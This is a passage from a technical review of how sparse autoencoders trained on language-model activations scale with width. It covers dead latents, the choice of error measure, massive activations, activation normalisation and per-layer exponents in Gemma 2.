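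OpenAI's auxiliary loss needs less compute, adding about 10 per cent. For each token, it selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce a reconstruction ê of the error vector e. It then adds ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the training loss. Gao and colleagues set the number of selected latents according to the size of the activation vector, not the width of the autoencoder. The loss can therefore train about half of 1,000 dead latents on each token, but only 0.04 per cent of 1.2 million, roughly the number of dead latents in OpenAI's largest autoencoder. Revival could be slower at large widths as a result, although OpenAI found that training wasn't extremely sensitive to the number selected.

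The auxiliary loss can also hide large differences between designs. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), almost no latents were dead when training included this loss, but without it 61 to 83 per cent were dead at three layers of the main subject model. Scoring each latent by how well its direction matched the input, regardless of the input's size, reduced this to 28–72 per cent. A study that turns off the auxiliary loss to save compute may therefore get a very different curve.

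Another countermeasure is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to inputs that resemble the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the combination of this initialization and the auxiliary loss. The initialization rule is the same at every width, but its benefit may take longer to appear in wide autoencoders. With either method, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell, so stopping a wide autoencoder's training too soon may leave it with both undertrained latents and extra dead ones.

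Wang and colleagues also started the encoder as the decoder's transpose, but restricted the initial directions to those in which the activations vary most. This nearly eliminated dead latents at a width of 32,768 but left many at the largest widths. They then added SparseAdam, an optimiser that avoids stale momentum by updating only the weights with non-zero gradients. At one million latents, the combination reduced the share of dead latents from 87 per cent to under 1 per cent. A method that prevents dead latents at one width therefore needs checking at the others.

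In Anthropic's January 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread update, Conerly and colleagues set each latent's initial encoder bias so that the latent activates on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the width. About 10,000 latents are therefore active on each input at initialization, whatever the width, but the average latent is active on 61 per cent of inputs at a width of 16,384 and 1 per cent at 1,048,576.

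The same recipe adds a small penalty for latents that stay below their activation threshold. The penalty sums over all such latents, so with a fixed coefficient it grows roughly in proportion to the width n. Conerly and colleagues note that its proper scale depends on how often latents activate, so at fixed sparsity the coefficient should fall as 1/n. If a study kept their default of 3 × 10⁻⁶ across a 64-fold range of widths, the penalty would be about 64 times as strong at the largest width as at the smallest.

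Newer methods may make some of these adjustments unnecessary. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains training to keep latents from dying. It reports almost no dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, compared with about 20 per cent in standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents. The method also reduced the number of dead latents in TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, but these tests don't show how it behaves with millions.

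### A weather model where width made no difference

A flat curve can be hard to interpret. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, for example, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, at four widths from 2,048 to 16,384 latents and five values of k from 16 to 256. In the sparsest autoencoders, width had no measurable effect on validation loss.

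One explanation is that a few active latents can't make use of a larger dictionary for this model. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that dead latents could also be responsible. They used OpenAI's auxiliary loss and counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated for 5 million embeddings, the weather model's equivalent of tokens. Reviving dead latents took much longer in autoencoders with low k, especially at large widths, and in some, the share of live latents never reached 90 per cent.

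For comparison, OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4 predicts that the loss at k = 32 falls by about 20 per cent over the same range of widths. GraphCast is a very different network, so this is only a rough guide. For dead latents alone to cancel an eightfold increase in width, about seven eighths of the latents in the widest autoencoder would have to be dead, assuming that all latents in the narrowest were alive and that live latents were equally useful at every width. Having fewer than 90 per cent of latents alive is compatible with that, but also with a much smaller loss of capacity.

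The fixed learning rate is another possible cause. MacMillan and Ouellette also used each embedding only once, which limited how long the sparse autoencoders had to recover. Training them longer, with the learning rate tuned at each width, would show whether the curve stays flat once nearly all the latents are alive.

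## Which error should be plotted: raw, normalised or per token?

An autoencoder has a separate error on every token, but a scaling curve plots one number per autoencoder, so the errors must be combined. Dividing the average error by a constant does not change the exponent, but weighting tokens differently can. It can also make the same autoencoder look nearly perfect or mediocre. At a single layer, squared error divided by a fixed baseline is the safest choice, as long as a few tokens with enormous activations don't dominate it.

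### What each measure averages

Write xᵢ for the activation vector of token i, x̂ᵢ for its reconstruction, μ for the mean activation and N for the number of tokens. Four measures are common:

- Raw squared error: (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²
- Normalised error: Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − μ‖²
- Mean per-token ratio: (1/N) Σ (‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ‖²)
- Mean cosine distance: (1/N) Σ (1 − cos θᵢ), where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x̂ᵢ

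Normalised error is computed by summing over all tokens before dividing, so its denominator is a single number, c. If the raw error follows A·n^(−α) + B, the normalised error follows (A/c)·n^(−α) + B/c. Normalising therefore scales A and the floor B by the same factor and leaves the exponent α unchanged.

Some baselines use ‖xᵢ‖² without subtracting the mean. This makes the baseline larger, because the average of ‖x‖² equals the average of ‖x − μ‖² plus ‖μ‖². If the mean vector accounted for a quarter of the average squared length of GPT-4's activations, OpenAI's floor of 0.192 at k = 50 would become 0.144, but the exponent would stay at 0.181. Floors measured against different baselines therefore can't be compared directly.

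A variant in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the squared error with the variance of the error in each dimension, which ignores any constant offset between activations and reconstructions. The decoder's learned bias should remove most of that offset on the training text, but not necessarily on other text.

Raw error, normalised error and the mean per-token ratio are all weighted sums of the same squared errors. The per-token ratio gives token i a weight proportional to 1/‖xᵢ‖², while the other two weight all tokens equally. If researchers test every autoencoder on the same tokens, these weights don't vary with width. The choice of measure then affects the exponent only if the error falls faster on some tokens than on others. Suppose half of the raw error comes from tokens on which it falls with an exponent of 0.05, and half from tokens with an exponent of 0.15. The combined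 curve has a local exponent of 0.10. If switching to the per-token ratio raises the first group's share of the error to 80 per cent, the local exponent drops to 0.07.

Averaging ratios over batches makes each token's weight depend on which other tokens share its batch. Suppose two batches each have a squared error of 10, but the baseline is 100 for one and 1,000 for the other because it contains a token with a very large activation. The average of the two ratios is 0.055, but the pooled ratio is 20/1,100, or 0.018. If a team evaluated its widest autoencoders in smaller batches to save memory, the weights would vary with width and could change the slope of the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues computed the normalising constant for their main loss once, at the start of training, rather than for each batch.

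### How a few huge tokens hide a poor fit

At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as those at other positions, so its squared length is more than 100 times as large. In the 64-token contexts OpenAI used, the first position therefore accounts for at least 61 per cent (100/163) of the total squared length. It is also by far the easiest position to reconstruct.

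Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the first position perfectly but leaves 20 per cent of the squared length unexplained everywhere else. If those other positions hold 39 per cent of the total squared length, its pooled ratio is 0.39 × 0.20, or about 0.08. In a 1,024-token context, the first position would hold only 9 per cent of the total, and an equally good autoencoder would score 0.18. Longer contexts also include more late tokens, which Gao and colleagues found harder to reconstruct, perhaps because their activations contain more features.

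OpenAI avoided most of the first-token problem by scaling every activation to unit length before training. This cuts the first position's share to 1/64. The normalised error and the mean per-token ratio then differ only by a constant factor.

The figure of 61 per cent is a lower bound, and a few huge activations can dominate the total far more than that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with k = 64 at the middle layers of ten language models. In these layers, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction, mostly because of huge values that the model produces at a few positions. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the normalised error splits exactly:

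total error = w · (error along the direction) + (1 − w) · (error outside it)

The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total error was about 1 − w times the error outside that direction. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations.

| Model | Dominant direction's share | Total error | Error outside it | Rise in prediction loss |
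|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

By total error, the Qwen autoencoder is the best of the four. Outside the dominant direction, it is the worst.

Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 autoencoders with 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents, which show how this affects a scaling curve. The total error fell from 0.0080 to 0.0059, and the error outside the dominant direction fell from 0.176 to 0.131. Both errors give an exponent of 0.215 when fitted without a floor, although their levels differ by a factor of 22. The three-point formula gives a floor of 0.004 for the total error and 0.095 for the error outside the dominant direction. Neither floor is reliable, because the widths are small and the training was equal. But the estimated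 share of variance that greater width cannot recover is either 0.4 per cent or 9.5 per cent, depending on the measure.

The dominant direction's share of the variance differs between layers, which distorts comparisons of their error levels. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the share is 10 per cent after the first layer, 93 per cent after the fifth and 45 per cent after the eleventh. If an autoencoder at each of these layers reconstructed the dominant direction perfectly and left 15 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained, the total errors would be 0.135, 0.010 and 0.082, even though the autoencoders fitted everything else equally well.

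The dominant direction may deserve its weight because the language model depends on it, but this argument is weaker for GPT-2 than for Qwen. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's activations along this direction with their overall average, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Using the average for each token position instead left the loss at 3.93. The signal is therefore important in GPT-2 but almost entirely predictable from position, so there is little to gain from extra latents that capture it. In Qwen, by contrast, using the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

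Leaving out the first position fixes the problem in only some models. It cut the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7 per cent. Removing activations with extreme norms worked better for Qwen Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. At the layers tested, dropping about 0.8 per cent of activations reduced the ratio of outside error to total error from 92–220 to about 1.03. Scaling each activation also works. For the same OpenAI autoencoder on GPT-2, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the scaled ones. OpenAI used the same scaling for GPT-4, so its published GPT-4 losses are probably free of this distortion.

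Vision models show the same pattern. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) compared normalised errors on all image tokens with those on unusually large ones, and the large tokens had lower error in all 12 vision encoders tested. In one version of DINOv2, the error was 0.039 for all tokens and 0.001 for the large ones. The large tokens also used only 7 latents on average, compared with 29 overall, so they can distort the average sparsity as well.

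Large activations aren't always easy to reconstruct, though. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that a standard autoencoder and one that scores latents mainly by direction both explain about 0.77 of the variance. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard design scored −184 and the other +0.33. A score below zero means predicting the mean would have been better. Scores for subsets have their own baselines, so they don't average to the overall score. If the error on high-norm tokens falls with width at a different rate from the error on other tokens, the choice of measure changes the exponent too.

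### Why a plain average of ratios is unstable

Dividing each token's error by its own squared length stops tokens with very large activations from dominating the mean, but gives enormous weight to tokens with very small ones. Suppose 999 tokens have a ratio of 0.30 and one token with a very small activation has a ratio of 500. The mean is 0.80. If a wider autoencoder lowers the 999 ratios to 0.25 but raises the last one to 600, the mean rises to 0.85, even though the error fell on 999 of the 1,000 tokens.

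Zaher and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma 2. They used per-token ratios without subtracting the mean activation, and found that a heavy upper tail dominated the plain average and pulled it away from the median. They switched to a 5/95 trimmed mean:

1. Compute the ratio for every token.
2. Discard the lowest 5 per cent and the highest 5 per cent.
3. Average the remaining 90 per cent.
4. Compute the average number of active latents on the same tokens.

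Using the same tokens in the last step matters because the plain average of active latents was unstable as well.

To check the trimmed mean, the team repeated its analysis with the median, the geometric mean and cosine distance. The R² values stayed within 0.03, which supports the paper's main finding. These values describe how error varies across layers and how well geometry predicts the exponents of left-out layers, so 0.03 isn't a margin of error for the exponents themselves. If a different measure made every exponent 20 per cent larger, R² would not change.

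Trimming can also hide differences in how autoencoders scale. Suppose that when width grows eightfold, the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.25 on 95 per cent of tokens and from 1.2 to 0.6 on the hardest 5 per cent. The trimmed mean discards the hard tokens and gives a no-floor exponent of 0.088, while the full mean gives 0.122. If the hard tokens didn't improve, the full mean would give 0.071, but the trimmed mean would still give 0.088. This matters for wide autoencoders because their extra latents tend to represent rare features, and the tokens that contain those features may be among the hardest.

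Trimming can also discard different tokens for different autoencoders, since it depends on each autoencoder's errors. A token in the worst 5 per cent at one width may count towards the average at another. Fixing the set of tokens in advance, for example by excluding those with extreme norms, would avoid this. Reporting the error on the excluded tokens separately would show whether it scales differently.

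### Cosine distance gives a different slope

Cosine distance ignores vector length, so very large or small activations don't distort it, but it also doesn't measure errors in length. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but is 10 per cent too short has a cosine distance of zero and a squared-error ratio of 0.01. This is a drawback when comparing designs, because an L1 penalty, unlike TopK, shrinks feature activations.

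If a reconstruction has r times the length of the original, then

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² = 1 + r² − 2r cos θ

This ratio is smallest when r = cos θ, where it equals 1 − cos²θ. For small errors, that is about twice the cosine distance, so the two measures scale almost identically, but errors at low sparsity are too large for this approximation. If every token had the same ratio and r = cos θ, ratios of 0.480 and 0.390 would correspond to cosine distances of 0.279 and 0.219. Over an eightfold range of widths, these values would give no-floor exponents of 0.100 for the ratio and 0.116 for cosine distance. Cosine distance is useful for checking whether a pattern across layers depends on norms, but its exponents shouldn't be compared with those from squared error.

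### Adding a sparsity penalty to the loss

In Anthropic's April 2024 update to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the full training loss, including the L1 penalty, because they had no gold-standard measure of autoencoder quality and found this loss a useful proxy. Using it to divide compute between width and training length makes sense, because the optimiser minimises the same loss. But the curve combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty, and the two may change at different rates.

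Suppose the reconstruction error falls from 0.480 to 0.390 over an eightfold range of widths, while the penalty contributes a constant 0.30. The total falls from 0.780 to 0.690, so an exponent fitted without a floor is 0.059 instead of 0.100. In a fit with a floor, the constant penalty would raise the floor by 0.30, although the penalty does not measure unexplained activations. If the penalty also changed with width, the exponent could move in either direction.

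The weight on the penalty also matters a great deal. In the same update, Conerly and colleagues report that raising it from 2 to 10 increased the normalised error from 0.095 to 0.255 and reduced the average number of active latents from 82 to 9. Their autoencoders had 131,072 latents and were trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues warn that losses with different weights are not comparable. They found qualitatively similar trends with other combinations of squared error and sparsity, but the exponents may still differ.

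### Reconstruction error and the language model's own loss

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but some directions may affect the language model's output more than others. A more direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the rest of the model and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and this rise when they fixed the sparsity and varied only the width. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable substitute for the rise in loss when plotting a curve at one layer and one k, although the exponent changes. If the rise in loss were proportional to the error raised to the power 1.5, a no-floor width exponent of 0.10 would become 0.15.

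The relation between squared error and prediction loss depends on the design of the autoencoder. At the same squared error, TopK autoencoders raised the prediction loss less than the other designs did. The relation also did not hold when the researchers changed k after training.

Across layers, the two measures can even move in opposite directions. In GPT-2 small, normalised error rises through most of the network and then improves at the last two layers, while the damage to predictions keeps growing. First positions show a similar mismatch: they have the lowest normalised error, yet replacing activations with reconstructions harms predictions there more than elsewhere. The comparison between models in the table is starker still. The Qwen autoencoder has about 180 times less total error than the Gemma one, but raises the prediction loss by more. (The models may also differ in how sensitive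 they are to errors.)

Downstream loss also has a baseline problem. Many studies report the fraction of loss recovered, which is 0 when zeros replace the activations and 1 when the model is untouched. Replacing the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but that GPT-4 with the reconstructions had the same loss as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

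## How do the activation site and its normalisation change the curve?

The exponent at one layer of a language model can be nearly twice the exponent at another, so a law fitted at a single site is a poor guide to the rest of the network. The way researchers scale activations before training also changes the curve, because it determines how much each token counts in the loss. Both effects make it hard to tell whether larger models really scale worse.

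### Scaling activations before training

Lieberum and colleagues note that the lengths of activation vectors can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. This affects any autoencoder trained with a sparsity penalty. If every activation vector becomes 10 times as long, the squared error grows 100-fold but an L1 penalty grows 10-fold, so the same penalty weight λ has a tenth of its former effect.

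Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average vector length is √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The April 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that a given λ should then mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. The thread's January 2025 recipe uses a different activation function and penalty but the same normalisation.

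For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues also scaled activations by a fixed constant, but chose it to make their average squared length 1. They wanted to reuse the same sparsity settings at every layer and site. After training, they folded the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that users could feed in raw activations.

A few very long vectors raise Gemma Scope's constant, the root-mean-square length, much more than Anthropic's, the average length. If 999 vectors have length 1 and one has length 100, the average length is 1.1, but the root-mean-square length is 3.3. Adding the long vector would therefore make Gemma Scope's rule shrink the ordinary vectors by a factor of 3.3, and Anthropic's by a factor of 1.1. Gemma Scope avoids the worst of this by leaving out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

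Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scale each token's activation vector separately. They take activations just after layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters the next component. They then subtract the mean of each vector's entries and divide the vector by its length, so every vector has length 1. Layer normalisation, with its learned weights moved into the next component, has already done nearly the same thing, so this extra step mostly changes the units.

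The table compares Gemma Scope's constant with per-token scaling for two tokens. Token A has length 10 and token B has length 1, and the autoencoder leaves 20 per cent of each one's squared length unexplained.

| Scaling | Loss from A | Loss from B | Saved by cutting A's share to 19% | Saved by reconstructing B perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0.396 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Per token | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.200 |

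Scaling all activations by one constant means that a tiny improvement on A reduces the loss five times as much as a perfect reconstruction of B, whereas with per-token scaling the perfect reconstruction of B reduces it 20 times as much as the tiny improvement on A. The value of the constant doesn't change the 100-to-1 weighting, because it multiplies both tokens' errors equally. This weighting affects which latents the autoencoder learns, unlike the choice of error measure after training.

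A sparsity penalty adds to the imbalance. Gemma Scope's penalty is the same for every active latent, regardless of the length of the token's activation vector. B's squared error is a hundredth of A's, so the penalty is 100 times as strong for B relative to the error, and B will tend to have fewer active latents. With an L1 penalty, the factor is 10. A TopK autoencoder uses k latents for every token under either rule.

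Gao and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the model itself applies layer normalisation before using the residual stream. This is a good argument, but length still affects the model's computation, because later layers add their outputs to the raw vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Reconstructions therefore need their length restored before they go back into the raw stream. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains a single autoencoder on activations from several layers, standardises each token's activation vector and stores its mean and standard deviation for this purpose. It also divides each token's error by the squared length of the standardised vector, but these vectors all have nearly the same length, so this mostly rescales the error by a constant.

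### Centring and whitening

Per-token scaling doesn't remove an offset that all tokens share. Simon and colleagues give the example of a vector with one entry near 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. Dividing the vector by its length turns these values into roughly 1 and 0.001, so the offset is as dominant as before. Subtracting the vector's own average entry hardly helps either, but subtracting the dataset's mean activation vector removes the offset.

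This can make the usable width differ between layers. With the same autoencoder design and training settings, Simon and colleagues found over 80 per cent dead latents in early layers of ESM3, a protein model, and under 20 per cent in later ones. At a nominal width of 8,192, that would leave fewer than 1,640 live latents in an early layer and more than 6,550 in a later one. Subtracting the mean removed nearly all the dead latents at initialisation in both ESM3 and AlphaFold3. They could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, so this problem mainly affects biological and vision models.

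Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens, so that activations vary equally along each one. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that regularised whitening lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4 per cent but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Whether whitening helped therefore depends on which error one reports.

They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside that direction by 37.6 per cent, and the total error also fell. Standard autoencoders must reconstruct the dominant direction too, so they have less capacity for the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations in three models, including Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction.

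None of these experiments fits a width curve under two normalisation rules, so the effect of normalisation on the exponent is unmeasured. It could be small if the error falls at the same rate with width for tokens with large and small activation norms.

### The same penalty at different sites

Scaling by a constant puts λ in comparable units, but the same λ can still produce different levels of sparsity. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Conerly and colleagues list results for autoencoders with 131,072 latents at two sites in a four-layer model. At λ = 5, the normalised error is 0.125 on the hidden neurons of the MLP (the transformer's feed-forward component) and 0.163 on the residual stream, so the MLP neurons seem easier to reconstruct.

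But the MLP autoencoder uses 70 active latents on average and the residual-stream one only 33. At λ = 10, the MLP autoencoder uses 26 latents, with an error of 0.185. Interpolating between the two MLP results gives an error of about 0.17 at 33 active latents, slightly worse than the residual stream. The apparent advantage of the MLP neurons came from the extra active latents. Comparing width curves from the two sites at the same λ would have the same problem, and the difference in sparsity might also change with width.

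### OpenAI's sweep of GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders at four sites in each layer of GPT-2 small. Two were the residual stream after the attention step and after the MLP step, and the other two were the vectors those steps add to the stream. The best learning rate varied with layer and site, but stayed within a factor of two. A twofold difference is as large as the adjustment the 1/√n rule makes for a fourfold change in width, so using one rate for all sites could leave some of them noticeably mistuned.

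Earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. A study that uses the same number of tokens for every layer would therefore stop training further from convergence in the early layers, which may make those layers' curves too flat.

Normalised error rose until the last two layers on the residual stream, but peaked around layer 6 of 12 for the vectors that attention and the MLP add. A depth profile measured at one type of site may therefore have the wrong shape for another. A site with high error also doesn't necessarily have a shallow curve.

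Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose their main sites because they expected them to be useful, not because they were typical. They wanted a late layer that had many features but wasn't yet specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, they used a layer three quarters of the way through, after early results on the last layer looked worse. In GPT-4, they used a layer five sixths of the way through.

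### Exponents at 68 layers of Gemma 2

The structure of the data alone can change the exponent substantially. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random Gaussian noise, the exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. The exponent probably also varies between layers of a language model.

Zaher and colleagues measured how much the exponent varies across layers, using 312 residual-stream autoencoders from the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 from the 42 layers of the 9B model. At each layer, they interpolated the losses to common sparsity levels and fitted a surface over width and sparsity, without a floor. At k = 50, the exponent starts high near the input, falls to a local minimum in the middle layers, rises to a peak about five sixths of the way through the model and falls again in the final layers.

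That late peak, at roughly 0.15, is below the highest value in the network. The no-floor exponents at the 2B model's three showcase layers run from 0.12 to 0.23. If these exponents are taken at face value, halving the loss requires an autoencoder about 20 times as wide at 0.23 and about 320 times as wide at 0.12.

To explain the variation, the team measured the shape of the cloud of activations at each layer, using different documents from those used to measure reconstruction error. One measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. The best single predictor of the exponent, however, was a measure of curvature:

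1. Estimate the layer's intrinsic dimension, t, from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours.
2. Take an activation's 30 nearest neighbours, find the t directions that capture most of their variance, and record the share of variance left over.
3. Repeat this with the 200 nearest neighbours.
4. Subtract the first share from the second, set negative results to zero, and average over the layer.

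On a flat sheet, the two shares are about equal. On a curved one, the larger neighbourhood bends away from the plane, so more variance is left over. (The measure could also rise if the larger neighbourhood took in points from a separate cluster, so it isn't purely a measure of curvature.)

Layers with more curvature had lower exponents. Curvature alone accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in exponents between layers in the 2B model and 93 per cent in the 9B model. Zaher and colleagues think much of this association is due to the floor, which lowers the fitted exponent when the fit omits a floor term.

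### Is it geometry or just depth?

Curvature changes steadily through the network, so it might predict the exponents only because it tracks depth. Zaher and colleagues tested this by dividing the layers into four contiguous blocks and predicting the exponents in each block from the other three. They also dropped the layers next to the held-out block so that a model couldn't interpolate from them. The table gives R² for a fit to all layers and for the held-out blocks. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

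| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held out | 9B, all layers | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Cubic spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Curvature and intrinsic dimension | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The geometric model is clearly more accurate on held-out blocks than the polynomials and splines, but those are weak baselines. They often make large errors outside the range they were fitted to, even when the underlying trend is smooth. The geometric model also has the advantage of using measurements from the held-out layers themselves. Any other property that varies smoothly with depth and can be measured at each layer, such as how quickly an autoencoder converges there, might predict the held-out blocks equally well.

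A more direct test checked whether geometry could predict the variation in the exponent that the depth spline left unexplained. It couldn't on held-out layers, and depth couldn't predict what geometry left unexplained either. The spline left only 1.5 per cent of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 0.8 per cent in the 9B model, and most of that was noise, so there was little to predict. The Gemma data therefore support geometry as a useful predictor of the exponent but can't establish it as the cause.

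Neighbouring layers also have very similar exponents, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99, so 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations. The team allowed for this by sliding the exponent profile along the layers and comparing each shifted version with the geometry. The true alignment matched the geometry better than any shifted version, giving p-values of 0.038 and 0.024, the smallest possible with 26 and 41 alignments.

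Training could explain part of the profile. Gemma Scope used the same learning rate at every layer and the same token budget for a given width. To lower an exponent from 0.23 to 0.12 over a fourfold range of widths, undertraining would have to raise the wider autoencoder's loss by about 16 per cent, which seems too much. A 5 per cent increase would account for about a third of the difference. Slow convergence in early layers would lower the exponents there, so it can't explain why they start high, but it might explain why the wider autoencoder had the higher loss at the first two layers of the 9B model.

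Normalisation leaves another mismatch, because Gemma Scope's training weights tokens by the squared length of their activations, while Zaher and colleagues' error measure gives equal weight to every token that survives trimming. If the spread of lengths differs between layers, the mismatch does too. A few huge activations probably don't explain it in Gemma Scope, where Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was close to the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside that direction was typically about 2.1 times the total, so curves fitted to that collection will need more care.

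### The test on synthetic surfaces

Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial datasets in which they could set intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. Each is a sheet in a 128-dimensional space:

x(z) = Uz + (a/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ cos(wⱼ·z + φⱼ)

z is a list of t coordinates, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the matrix U maps them onto a flat sheet. The sum bends the sheet with m = 256 waves in random directions, and a sets how strongly it bends. The team varied t from 4 to 16 and a from about 0.3 to 5, and left 13 sheets flat.

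On each sheet, they trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096. Training at each width continued until, on every sheet, the error on fresh points had either improved by less than 1 per cent over four consecutive checks, 500 steps apart, or fallen below 0.001. The limit was 20,000 steps. Unlike the Gemma Scope schedule, this rule gives more time to widths that converge more slowly, but the peak learning rate was the same at all five widths.

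The main analysis covers the 113 curved sheets with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7. In sheets of lower dimension, 32 active latents are enough to cover both the directions within the sheet and those in which it bends, so curvature needn't limit the reconstruction. The table gives the share of variation each property explained.

| Outcome | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
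| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

The rate depended mostly on intrinsic dimension. The remaining error depended mostly on curvature and was almost zero for the flat sheets. This is good evidence that the shape of the data can change a scaling curve when the training rule stays the same.

The synthetic experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of the Gemma results, which is that curvature raises the floor and the higher floor flattens the slope of a fit with no floor term. The rate in the synthetic experiment is also the slope of such a fit, so curvature should have flattened it too, but curvature alone explained only 9 per cent of the variation in the rate.

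The results could be reconciled if curvature raises the error by the same factor at every width instead of adding a floor. Suppose the error at 256 latents is 0.010 on one sheet and 0.040 on a more curved sheet, and both fall with an exponent of 0.3. At 4,096 latents, the errors are 0.0044 and 0.0174. The more curved sheet still has four times the error and the same slope, although neither curve has a floor. Zaher and colleagues call the error at 4,096 latents a stand-in for the floor, not the floor itself. Wider autoencoders on the same sheets could show whether the error eventually stops falling.

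### What a law from one layer can predict

Anthropic's 2024 scaling study used the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues warned that the details would probably vary with the model and layer. OpenAI's joint law also comes from a single layer. A law fitted at one site can still help researchers plan a larger autoencoder at that site.

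Using a scaling law away from the site where it was fitted is much riskier. If GPT-4's exponents followed the same pattern as Gemma's, the layer OpenAI chose would be near the late peak in the exponent, and its law would overestimate how quickly loss falls with width in the middle layers. In Gemma, lowering the exponent from 0.15 to 0.12 raises the width needed to halve the loss from about 100 times to about 320 times. The Gemma profile covers only the residual stream. Gemma Scope also includes autoencoders for attention and MLP outputs at every layer, at two widths each, so researchers could fit exponents there in the same way, without a loss floor, and would not need to train anything new.

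### Do larger models scale worse?

Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family at k = 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same normalised error, and the exponent was worse. This is a direct measurement for a fixed number of active latents, but it is less clear that the activations of larger models are inherently harder to reconstruct.

Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so 32 active latents are a smaller fraction of the vector's dimension. In OpenAI's joint law, a smaller k means a lower exponent. If the exponent depends on k divided by the vector's dimension, a model with vectors half as long as GPT-4's would have an exponent of 0.192 at k = 32, the same as GPT-4 at k = 64. GPT-4's exponent at k = 32 is 0.163. Halving the reducible error at k = 32 would therefore take about 37 times the width in the smaller model and 71 times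 in GPT-4, even though the two would scale identically at the same ratio of k to dimension.

Whether to match k or the ratio of k to the number of dimensions depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to explain each token with 32 latents should hold k fixed. Testing whether larger models have less compressible activations would require knowing whether those models represent more features per token, which can't be determined by matching either quantity.

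Depth is a smaller problem within the GPT-4 family, because OpenAI used the same relative depth throughout. But the same relative depth needn't fall at the same point on every model's exponent profile, and near a peak a small shift could change the ranking. The comparison between GPT-2 small, with an exponent of about 0.26, and GPT-4, with 0.163 at k = 32, is even less controlled, because the relative depths, vector dimensions and training settings all differ.

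Zaher and colleagues provide a limited check in Gemma 2, where they fitted the relation between geometry and exponent in one model and used it to predict exponents in the other. Using curvature alone, the relation from the 2B model explained 92 per cent of the variation in the 9B model's exponents, and the reverse prediction explained 97 per cent. Neither prediction included a term for model size, and a large shift between the models would have lowered these scores. Size therefore seems to have little effect beyond its effect on geometry, at least in this pair. However, the two models' activation vectors have 2,304 and 3,584 entries, so the share-of-dimensions explanation would predict a difference in exponent of only about 0.02, which this test could easily miss.

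## How should sparsity be matched across widths and architectures?

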